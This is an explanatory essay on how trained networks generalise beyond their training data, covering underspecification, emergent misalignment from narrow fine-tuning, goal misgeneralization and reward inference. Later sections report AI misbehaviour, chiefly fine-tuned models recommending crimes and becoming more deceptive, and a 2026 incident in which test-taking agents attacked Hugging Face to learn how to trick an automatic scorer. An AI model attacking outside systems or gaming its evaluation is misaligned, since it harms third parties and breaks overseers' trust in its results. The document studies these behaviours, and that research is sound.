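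D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on the training distribution. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs gave little or no indication of which networks would do better on the pixelated versions.

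Average accuracy can also hide disagreement about individual images. For one set of object types, a typical pair of the 50 networks gave different answers on 25% of ordinary photographs and 51% of photographs showing the same types of object in unusual settings.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in medical systems. They trained ten networks to detect an eye disease from photographs of the retina, and performance varied more between networks on images from a camera type missing from the training data. Two of the networks had almost identical calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and the actual frequency of disease) on every familiar camera type, but clearly different calibration on the new one.

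These results show that success on familiar inputs doesn't determine behaviour on unfamiliar ones, but they don't show that this behaviour is unconstrained. Guessing among the 1,000 possible labels for the photographs would score 0.1%. If nearly all of the 50 networks scored within a few points of 20% on images that were nothing like their training data, the networks had much in common.

Later work shows that the differences can persist through training. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes language models whose training data allowed two grammatical rules, one based on word order and the other on sentence structure. Accuracy on familiar sentences was stable and similar across seeds. On unfamiliar sentences, some runs settled on one rule, while others kept switching between the two throughout training. A developer who tested one of these unstable models could get a different result after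 a few thousand more training steps.

Larger models may vary less across random seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models converged early in training and then diverged. Larger models later converged again, but the smaller ones never did. Agreement was also less reliable for infrequent words, which the training data constrain least.

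Choosing the best of many seeds is an unreliable remedy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines proofs that small changes to an input will not change a network's answer. The correlation between how well seeds did on one set of test images and how well they did on another was at least 0.966 for networks trained on handwritten digits, but as low as 0.311 for networks trained on a dataset called Mars Frost.

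### Can a network misbehave skilfully with parts it never trained?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively bad, are much more constrained on unfamiliar inputs than other failures. His argument, which opens the discussion thread *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, concerns networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the loss.

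Gradient descent can't make part of a network capable if that part never or almost never affects the output during training, because the part gets no useful adjustment. A malign failure requires capability, so it must use parts of the network that also operate on the training distribution, although under different conditions.

Suppose the robot starts stealing parcels when it arrives at the hospital. To do this well, it has to find its way around, handle doors and avoid people, which it can only have learned to do in the office. If Christiano is right, honest training won't produce a robot with a separate, skilled program for theft that never ran before it reached the hospital. This would rule out a large class of spliced policies, those that combine two independently competent policies.

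The thread's author proposed a stronger conjecture, that a system too far from its training distribution to be aligned won't act intelligently either. One commenter rejects this outright, agreeing that any working machinery must have operated in training but arguing that it need not aim at the same goal on unfamiliar inputs, or at any goal related to the training loss. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization and have produced it in simple environments.

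The author also noticed a possible gap in the conjecture. A situation that is new as a whole may still present familiar inputs to some parts of a network. The hospital is new to the robot, but its door handles may be ordinary. Another contributor points out that all of a system's behaviour depends on abstractions that might fail outside training, and that those needed for alignment might fail before those needed for skill. For example, the robot may recognize authorized recipients by the blue badges that office staff wear. If hospital visitors also wear blue badges, the robot will hand them parcels, even though it still locates walls as well as it did before.

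The constraint also weakens as training broadens. The office robot has never practised deception, so a plan that depended on it would probably be clumsy. But a language model trained on a large part of the internet has learned to continue novels about poisoners, transcripts of fraud trials and posts by people who enjoy hurting others, so most of what it would need for malign behaviour has already been useful in training.

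### Limits on description length

A similar constraint comes from research on whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like internal structure. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, notes that an enormous lookup table could match the behaviour of any successful policy without that structure. To exclude such tables, Altair suggests limiting a policy's description length, which is roughly the size of the shortest program for it. A table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With one yes/no signal per step, there are 1,024 sequences of ten steps and about 10³⁰ of a hundred steps.

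The same limit rules out most spliced policies. Fewer than 2ᴸ⁺¹ programs are at most L bits long, so the limit allows fewer than 2ᴸ⁺¹ policies. If a robot can take any of four actions in each of N unfamiliar situations, there are 4ᴺ, or 2²ᴺ, ways for it to behave in them. When 2N is much larger than L, almost none of these has a short enough description.

The size of any actual network limits which policies it can represent. A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 billion bits, so for a given architecture there are at most 2 to the power of 16 billion such networks. They can produce at most a tiny fraction of the possible patterns of behaviour on, say, 20 billion unfamiliar inputs, and there are vastly more possible camera images than that. Training therefore can't return every possible spliced policy.

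But some splices are short. "Outside the office, deliver every parcel to the room next door" adds only one line to a competent robot's program, because it uses skills the robot already has. A limit on length excludes a long list of unrelated actions, which would mostly be harmless bungling, but it allows this robot, which skilfully delivers parcels to the wrong people. The limit therefore leaves much the same policies as Christiano's argument does.

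The limit can't be too strict either. Altair points out that a limit shorter than the description of a real agent may rule out every successful policy. Altair also suggests requiring policies to be robust, since any finite table may fail in some larger class of environments. This would exclude a splice if the larger class included the hospital, but someone would first have to show that the robot succeeds there.

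### Familiar accuracy as a predictor

The transfer rule for regret gives only an upper limit, and similar limits in classical machine learning theory allow accuracy on new data to vary widely. In experiments, accuracy often varies much less. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) evaluated more than 3,000 image models of many types on both familiar and unfamiliar data. In plots of one accuracy against the other, the models lay almost exactly on a line for many pairs of datasets.

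The line is straight only after a *probit* transformation, which converts each percentage to a position on a normal curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2. Suppose the line for a new dataset has a slope of 1 and lies one unit below the line of equal accuracy. A model with 84% accuracy on familiar data would get 50% on the new data, and a model with 98% would get 84%.

Miller and colleagues measured the fit with R², which is 1 if all the models lie exactly on the line. R² was 0.996 for 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested on a new collection assembled in a similar way. It was 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing the size of a model, the amount of data or the length of training generally moved the model along the line instead of off it.

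Miller and colleagues found an exception to this pattern when they trained networks to detect tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals and tested them on samples from a new hospital, where the staining and imaging were different. Among networks with 95% accuracy on familiar samples, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. The variation remained large even when they averaged the results for each type of network over ten training runs.

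Sometimes the relationship is reversed, and models with better accuracy on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports such cases. Developers who choose the model with the best accuracy on familiar data would then miss the models that do best on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this reversal.

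The regular lines are compatible with the variation that D'Amour and colleagues found. Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracy on familiar data differed widely, and much of that difference carried over to new data. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues compared had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data, so it couldn't explain their differences on new data.

Researchers can draw a line only if they have test results on the new dataset for at least some models. They cannot predict results on tissue samples from the slope for satellite images. Accuracy measures only how often a model is right, not what it does when it is wrong. Two hospital delivery robots could each deliver 80% of parcels correctly, while one returns the rest to the front desk and the other leaves them in the operating theatre.

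### What language models learn from narrow training

Experiments on *fine-tuning*, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset, give more evidence about how models misbehave. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave some shocking answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for dictators and recommendations to commit crimes. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

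Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that Betley and colleagues found 20% of answers misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course in a control experiment, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so it did not come from the code alone.

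The result bears directly on the splicing argument, because a spliced policy would have fit the new data. It would write insecure code when someone asks for code and otherwise behave exactly as before. Training instead produced a model that also behaved badly on questions the fine-tuning data did not cover.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to eight further domains, including health, law and car maintenance. For each domain they generated 6,000 questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set with three seeds and tested it on 44 prompts. Wrong answers in every domain led to broad misalignment, and correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

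Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a grader scores them. Rewarding bad answers again produced broad misalignment in several domains. A score carries much less information than a full written answer, so they suggest that training may draw on a representation of misaligned behaviour that the model already has.

Other narrow faults had different effects. When Wang and colleagues trained models that cheated on real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on answers written by people caused broad misalignment only if it made the model slightly incoherent or the model was slightly misaligned beforehand.

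Fine-tuning may not produce the narrow splice because a general solution is easier to reach. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared general solutions with narrow ones, in which the model misbehaves only on the subject of its training data. The general solution was much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues also searched for a narrow solution by fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, using five schedules for changing the size of the training steps. They found no meaningful example of a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but gave clearly better answers on other subjects. They varied only the schedule, so their search doesn't show that other methods would fail.

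The effect extends beyond malicious behaviour. Zhang and colleagues mention work by Betley and colleagues on "weird generalization", in which narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data leads to broader behaviour elsewhere. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless case. OpenAI rewarded a chatbot for metaphors about creatures when it was playing a nerdy character, and the habit spread to its other characters, so that it mentioned goblins in conversations where they made no sense.

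### How predictable is the spread?

Several groups have found patterns in where a fine-tuned behaviour appears. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning prompts in a model's internal activations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the model gave more malicious answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Li and colleagues calculated these figures from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer gave the best result, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate.

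The form of the data mattered as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

Zhao and colleagues studied system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. They trained 120 models, each to show one of four behaviours under one of 15 system prompts. The more a prompt's effect on the model's internal activations differed from that of having no special instructions, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

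They also tested the relationship by intervening. They first trained a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, then trained it to be sycophantic, or excessively agreeable, under that prompt. Its sycophancy under the playful prompt differed from its sycophancy under other prompts by only 5.6 points, compared with 26.0 points without the first step.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found linear relationships like those of Miller and colleagues. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic advice about one subject and measured how often the behaviour occurred on that subject and on others. For all 14 pairs of subjects in their main analysis, R² was at least 0.9. When they predicted results for a model left out of the fit, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice.

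The slope depended on which layers they trained. After training on unsafe medical advice, the slope for unsafe advice on do-it-yourself projects was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training only the last layers could therefore teach a model to give unsafe medical advice with less misbehaviour on other subjects. Models that behave alike on familiar questions can thus differ on others because of a training choice unrelated to the data.

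Whether misalignment appears also depends on the random seed and on when training stops. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 openly available models on secure and insecure code, with two seeds each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned from the insecure code with both seeds. Three others did so with one seed. In five of those seven runs, stopping earlier would have avoided the effect, with at least 90% of the coding behaviour already learned. Nadaf's own runs on a model with 14 billion parameters did not reproduce the difference between insecure code and the security course. Misaligned answers were, if anything, more common after the course version.

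Some of the reported effects may come from incidental features of the data. Wang and colleagues found that 200 benign examples were enough to reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly fast recovery, but attributes most of it to differences in response length. The models could cycle repeatedly between misalignment and recovery when the lengths were matched.

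Researchers still disagree about why narrow data have such broad effects, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the question as open. In Nadaf's main experiment, fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. Nadaf then blocked a small set of previously identified directions in the model's activations during fine-tuning, which reduced this to zero. Blocking a random set of the same size had no effect. This fits Christiano's view that skilled misbehaviour reuses existing machinery. But the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it did not produce the splice. Li and colleagues reject the explanation that the model adopts an evil character, because prompting a model to play one does not produce the same pattern of distances.

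These experiments give developers some basis for forecasting what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs, but no guarantee, since the forecasts depend on seeds, layers and data formats that a necessity theorem doesn't cover. A predictable model also isn't necessarily safe. Fine-tuning on insecure code would have been safer if it had produced a spliced policy that kept the old behaviour everywhere except in code, but the training method's inductive bias made that result less likely.

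## Can a goal be attributed on the evidence of familiar inputs?

The theorems about world models and memory take an agent's goals as given. An observer has to infer a system's own goal from its behaviour.

Suppose the delivery robot has always carried its parcels to a shelf in a corridor, and someone concludes that its goal is to reach the shelf. This could mean three things:

- As a *summary*, it means that the robot has acted in the corridor as a competent seeker of the shelf would.
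- As a *prediction*, it means that the robot will also head for the shelf in situations unlike those in its training.
- As a *mechanism*, it means that something inside the robot represents the shelf as the thing to reach, and that the robot uses this to choose its actions.

Success in training supports the summary, which only describes what the developers measured. It doesn't establish the prediction, because a spliced policy that heads for the shelf in the office and the car park everywhere else would have the same training record. It doesn't establish the mechanism either, since a stored table of moves could produce the same deliveries.

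The prediction can also be true without the mechanism, and vice versa. A large enough lookup table could make the prediction true without representing any goal. A robot could represent its target by a feature that identifies the shelf only in the office, such as a blue sign. It would then be pursuing a goal but would go to the wrong place in a hospital.

### Two goals in one corridor

Let the corridor have five squares in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east. Throughout training the shelf stands on square 5. At each step the robot moves one square west, moves one square east or stays where it is. A *reward function* gives each situation a number, and an agent with that reward function tries to collect as much as it can. Compare two of them:

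- The shelf reward is 1 for each step the robot spends at the shelf, and otherwise 0.
- The east reward is 1 for each step the robot spends on square 5, and otherwise 0.

In training, the shelf reward and the east reward have the same optimal policy, which is to move east from squares 1 to 4 and stay on square 5. Then a porter moves the shelf to square 1. The optimal policy for the shelf reward is now to move west and stay on square 1, while the optimal policy for the east reward is unchanged. From squares 2, 3 and 4, the two goals require opposite moves. A robot that starts on one of these squares and pursues one goal never collects any of the other reward, so its regret on the other goal is 1.

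Many other goals fit the training record equally well. The robot and the shelf can each be on any of five squares, which makes 25 combinations. Training covers only the five with the shelf on square 5. If the robot can't move the shelf itself, the rewards in the other 20 combinations make no difference to the best policy in training. If each of those rewards can be 0 or 1, then 2²⁰ (about a million) reward functions agree with the shelf reward on everything the robot has experienced. More deliveries to square 5 would not eliminate any of them.

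### What behaviour reveals about rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons this is difficult.

One kind of ambiguity about rewards is *representational*. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes what an agent should do. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four squares are therefore equivalent to 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Amin and Singh regard this choice of units as superficial. A constant reward function also fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal.

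The other is *experimental*. Two reward functions may require the same behaviour in the environment where the agent has been observed, but different behaviour in another. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a walled grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever one of the shortest paths to x allows. An observer can separate these explanations by rearranging the walls. If the agent then prefers y, 4 steps away, to x, 11 steps away, y must have some value. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ (about 21%) of what x is worth.

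Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities can remove the experimental ambiguity. The experimenter first finds the best and worst squares by making the agent choose between pairs of squares. For every other square, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst square. The odds at which the agent switches from one choice to the other reveal the square's reward, just as the ramp revealed the probability of a busy lift. One environment can test many squares at once, so about 21 environments are enough to measure the rewards of 100 squares to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Amin and Singh simulated ten-by-ten grids with a top reward of 10, the best of their methods that used only one environment misjudged some square's reward by more than 5.

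However, the proof assumes that the agent acts optimally for the same reward function in every environment. Like the uniform conditions in the theorems about world models, this assumption rules out a splice. If the robot pursued the shelf in the office and the east end in a hospital, no single reward function would describe it. The experimenter also has to watch the agent in each of the new environments, and a training record doesn't contain those observations.

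More data of the same kind may not help identify the goal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that several reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data. They work out which reward functions remain indistinguishable for several sources of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between pairs of behaviours. A reward function that fits the training record is primarily a summary of that record, like a utility function fitted to a set of choices.

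### Agents that may plan badly

So far we have assumed that the agent is optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They wanted to infer what people want, but their argument applies to any policy. They model a policy as the output of a *planner*, a rule that takes a reward function and produces a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

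A robot that always goes east might be rewarded for being in the east and plan well. It might instead be rewarded for avoiding the east but choose the worst move at every step. Or it might have no preferences and a planner that sends it east whatever the reward. Amin and Singh's experiments can't settle which explanation is right, because the ambiguity remains even if we know what the robot would do in every situation.

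Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest combination of planner and reward function doesn't single out the right answer. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the combination. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra instructions, so the opposite goal is about as simple as the true one. A combination that gives the agent no preferences needs little more than a description of the policy itself, so it is simpler than a realistic account of what the agent wants and where it goes wrong. Program length depends on the programming language, as they acknowledge, and someone could contrive a language in which the right answer is the shortest. They conclude that we need assumptions about the planner or the reward that we can't get from observation alone.

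All these combinations produce the same policy, so we can predict what this robot will do without knowing which one is correct. But they differ in how they explain its behaviour and in what they imply would happen if someone changed part of the system. For example, a robot rewarded for avoiding the east would turn round if the developers gave it a better planner.

Developers also know more about a trained system than an observer knows about a stranger. They chose the reward and saw the system learn to collect it, which gives them a reason to reject the perverse planner. But that evidence comes from familiar inputs, where the shelf reward and the east reward are the same.

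### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) provided the classic demonstration that training can give an agent the wrong one of two such goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained small neural networks to play simple video games. *Goal misgeneralization* happens when an agent keeps its skills on unfamiliar inputs but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

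In the game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When they tested it on levels with the coin in a random place, the agent still crossed them competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end.

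The agent reached the coin more often than a policy that couldn't see the coin would have, but this may not mean that the coin attracted it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, suggests that a standard agent could gain such an advantage just by learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues also placed the coin at random in some training levels. Doing so in just 2% of them greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin in the tests, and more randomization helped further. Low average regret cannot explain an effect this strong. An otherwise perfect agent that ignored the coin would miss it in at most 2% of the training levels, so its average regret would be at most 0.02. A developer who knew only that figure could not rule out such an agent, but training mostly moved away from it. Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*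 (2022) and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to reach coins anywhere.

The wrong goal was more persistent in a maze game where the agent had to find cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then repeated the training with the cheese placed at random within larger and larger regions around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then often the wrong place to go.

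In another maze, an agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. "Reach the yellow thing" and "reach the line" had fitted the training equally well, so the network's inductive bias determined which one the agent pursued.

An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to reward in training. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in training mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although it could use only half of them.

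The CoinRun agent also illustrates how hard it is to establish a goal as a mechanism. Its network had an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic gave much higher values at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference, so it seemed to value reaching the end wall. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. An actor that shared the critic's goal would have stopped at the wall, but this one went straight through all 114 times it got there. Someone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

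### A goal as the shortest good explanation

There is a good argument for attributing goals despite these ambiguities. We routinely attribute goals to people and animals on limited evidence, and often predict their behavior correctly. Suppose a robot starts from different squares, goes around people in its way and waits at closed doors, but always ends up at the shelf. "It is trying to reach the shelf" explains thousands of movements in a few words, while an explanation without a goal would have to list them one by one. In science, we generally expect a short explanation that fits varied data to hold for new data too, and the argument is that we should expect the same here.

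Langosco and colleagues use a formal version of this idea from earlier work by Orseau and colleagues. They compare how probable an observed path is if it comes from an agent pursuing one of many possible goals with how probable it is if it comes from a *device*, a simple rule that chooses each move from what is directly ahead. They tested the method on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The odds were about 8 million to one in favour of an agent for a policy that kept going to the goal's old position after the goal had moved. The probability of an agent was only about 7% for a policy that had memorized a single route and otherwise wandered at random. The method can therefore distinguish pursuit of a wrong goal from a loss of competence.

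The corridor example confirms this part of the defence. With three possible moves on each of five squares, a list of the robot's moves takes 5 × log₂ 3 bits, or about 8. For 1,000 corridors with people standing in different places, the list takes about 8,000 bits. A general method of finding routes, plus the instruction "go to the shelf", could be far shorter.

But "go to the east end" is about as short as "go to the shelf", and it explains every training move equally well. Suppose the east goal is 3 bits shorter and we treat each extra bit as halving an explanation's probability. The odds are then 8 to 1 in favour of the east goal, both before we see any data and after 10,000 training moves. Now suppose the shelf is on square 1 and the robot moves in the wrong direction 5% of the time. Each move west is 0.95/0.05, or 19, times as likely under the shelf goal as under the east goal. If errors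 are independent, two such moves are enough to change the odds to 361 to 8, or about 45 to 1, in favour of the shelf goal.

To predict which goal an agent will learn, we need to know which is simpler for the network and its training method, and we can't judge that by how short the goal sounds. "Reach the line" is shorter than "reach the yellow thing", but the agent trained on yellow lines usually went for the yellow gem. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour substitute goals that are easier to learn, for example because they depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback.

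The defence therefore works only if the tasks vary in ways that distinguish the candidate goals. The 100,000 CoinRun levels had different obstacles and enemies, but the coin was always at the end. Developers can distinguish the goals they think of, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin, but they can't be sure that the training tasks distinguish the intended goal from one they haven't thought of.

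### Goals in language-model agents

An agent built on a language model usually receives its goal in words, which may reduce the ambiguity. The agent still has to connect the words to its surroundings, and it may have other tendencies that the instructions don't mention. In experiments on emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning models on one subject changed their behavior on many others.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested an agent's behaviour and examined its model's internal activations. The agent had to reach a goal square in a two-dimensional grid. They compared its moves with optimal policies while varying the grid's size, the density of obstacles and the structure of the goals. Its performance depended on how hard the task was, but held up when they transformed the grid without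 making it harder and when there were several goals. This is better evidence of a goal than success in a single layout, because a habit that depended on one layout would probably have failed.

Arghal and colleagues found a coarse map inside the model, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with this map. When the model reasoned before acting, the information in its activations shifted from the layout of the grid towards the choice of the next move.

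These results partly support treating a goal as a mechanism, since the model represents where the goal is and acts consistently with that representation. But this consistency doesn't prove that the map causes the actions, just as encoding a world model doesn't prove that a system uses it. A goal square on a map is also much simpler than the motives that worry alignment researchers. Arghal and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests alone are not enough to characterize how agents represent and pursue their goals.

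### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder, a technology news site, initially reported from OpenAI's account that they did so to steal solutions to the test. In August, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed instead to be learning how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

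The attack alone was not enough to distinguish these motives, because an agent with either one might have hoped to find something useful at Hugging Face. OpenAI also gave METR about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared with each other.

METR used AI models to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. Of these agents, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The models classified about 60% as mainly motivated by understanding the scorer and about 30% as mainly motivated by finding solutions or records. METR adds that many agents were already very confident that their task was impossible, so they would have had little reason to look for a legitimate solution.

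The reasoning also revealed a false belief. The agents had already found a way to produce answers that would have earned full marks, but they held back because they thought the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI had not set up any such check. An observer who assumed that the agents understood the scoring might have concluded that they didn't care about their scores. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe, the goal we infer depends on what we assume about the agent's planning. Here the transcripts supplied much of the information needed to interpret the behaviour.

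It is harder to say how much the agents cared about each other. Some deliberately put their own task at risk to gather information for the rest, and METR found that they often gave altruistic reasons. But one agent that agreed to end its run early reasoned that it might already have almost no chance of success. If so, it gave up very little, and its choice is weak evidence of how it would weigh its own success against that of others. Another agent withdrew from a similar experiment because it thought the risk to its own task was too high. METR also reports a researcher's suggestion that the agents may have cooperated because OpenAI had trained them to do so in some cases, but the investigation did not cover this.

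METR's conclusion is fairly well supported as a summary of why the agents acted as they did that week. However, the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and they thought the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much of the analysis, was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it read.

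The agents' written reasoning is also evidence about mechanism, but the reason an agent gives may not be what drives its choice. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined with the broad hope of finding something interesting.

The evidence is weakest as a basis for prediction. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The obvious experiment is to rerun the same agents with one change, such as telling them truthfully that the scorer would not check their methods. If they then submitted their answers and left Hugging Face alone, that would support METR's account. But METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

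## Is there still a world model inside to find?

If interpretability researchers could find a world model inside a trained system, they could check what the system predicts and perhaps catch a dangerous plan before the system acts on it. Most necessity theorems, however, prove only that an observer could work out a world model from a sufficiently capable system's behaviour. They don't establish how the system produces that behaviour, so they don't guarantee that it contains such a model.

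### Two robots with one policy

A system's *behaviour* is the output it gives for each input, and its *structure* is the process that produces those outputs. *Behavior versus structure*, a short note on the theory of agents, illustrates the difference with x + x and 2x, which use different operations but give the same answer for every number. Sorting algorithms likewise use different steps to turn a given list into the same sorted list.

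Two delivery robots could have the same policy but choose their moves differently. One stores a floor plan and the lift's reliability, and simulates several routes before it moves. The other looks up each move in an enormous table that engineers worked out in advance. Richens and colleagues' method for recovering transition probabilities uses only a robot's choices between either-or goals, so it recovers the same model from both. The second robot's table encodes that the lift comes promptly 80% of the time, but the robot never calculates anything with that figure.

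Richens and colleagues point out that their method recovers how the environment works, which may differ from what the agent expects. A robot might have an accurate map but plan too badly to meet the regret condition. The method could then miss knowledge that a researcher would find in the robot's activations. The method can recover the agent's own expectations if we assume instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model. But this assumes the agent has a model, which is what the researcher wanted to establish.

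Researchers who study activations usually train a *probe*, a simple classifier meant to predict some fact from the activations, such as which floor the robot is on. They may then alter the activations and check whether the robot behaves as if the fact had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that some of the knowledge may be in the probe instead of the network. They also see a risk of circular reasoning in altering the activations, because an agent that adapts sensibly to such changes must already have something like a causal model. That risk seems smaller when researchers observe the adaptation than when they assume it.

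### A theorem about the inside

Conant and Ashby's theorem about regulators, Richens and Everitt's theorem about robust agents, and the coherence theorems all represent the agent as a single step from information to action. Because these proofs assume so little about the agent's internals, they can conclude only that it acts as if it had reconstructed the state of the world, or as if it maximized utility. Proving anything about its internal structure would require assumptions about that structure.

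Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* requires the regulator to store a summary of its first observations before it learns which game it has to play. The summary is an *information bottleneck* because any information the regulator later uses from those observations has to pass through it.

If the games are varied enough, the smallest summary that allows optimal play consists of the probabilities of the system's possible states, and the regulator uses them to choose its response. The regulator therefore uses the model as well as encoding it. The theorem doesn't settle how the regulator gets from the probabilities to a response. It could plan or look up the response in another table.

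Real networks only partly fit these assumptions. A recurrent network carries a fixed-size memory from one step to the next, so it has roughly this kind of bottleneck. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can use its whole input at every step, so it doesn't have to summarize it. Ordinary training also doesn't require either kind to store as little as possible.

If the regulator plays well only on familiar games, the theorem gives us a smaller model. Suppose a robot can take a lift, worth 1 if it is free and 0 if it is busy, or a ramp worth 0.6, and no other decision in training depends on whether the lift is free. Depending on what the robot sees in the morning, the probability that the lift is free is 0.3, 0.65 or 0.95. To choose perfectly, the robot needs to remember only whether this probability is above 0.6, so the smallest summary treats 0.65 and 0.95 as the same. In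 a building where the ramp is worth 0.8, the robot should take the ramp at 0.65 and the lift at 0.95, but if it kept only that summary, it can't tell the two cases apart.

### The agent structure problem

The general question is whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* credits this wording to Scott Garrabrant and notes that Wentworth described a theorem of this kind in 2022. Altair's working hypothesis is that an agent-like structure has a world model that it updates on observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values for choosing among those results.

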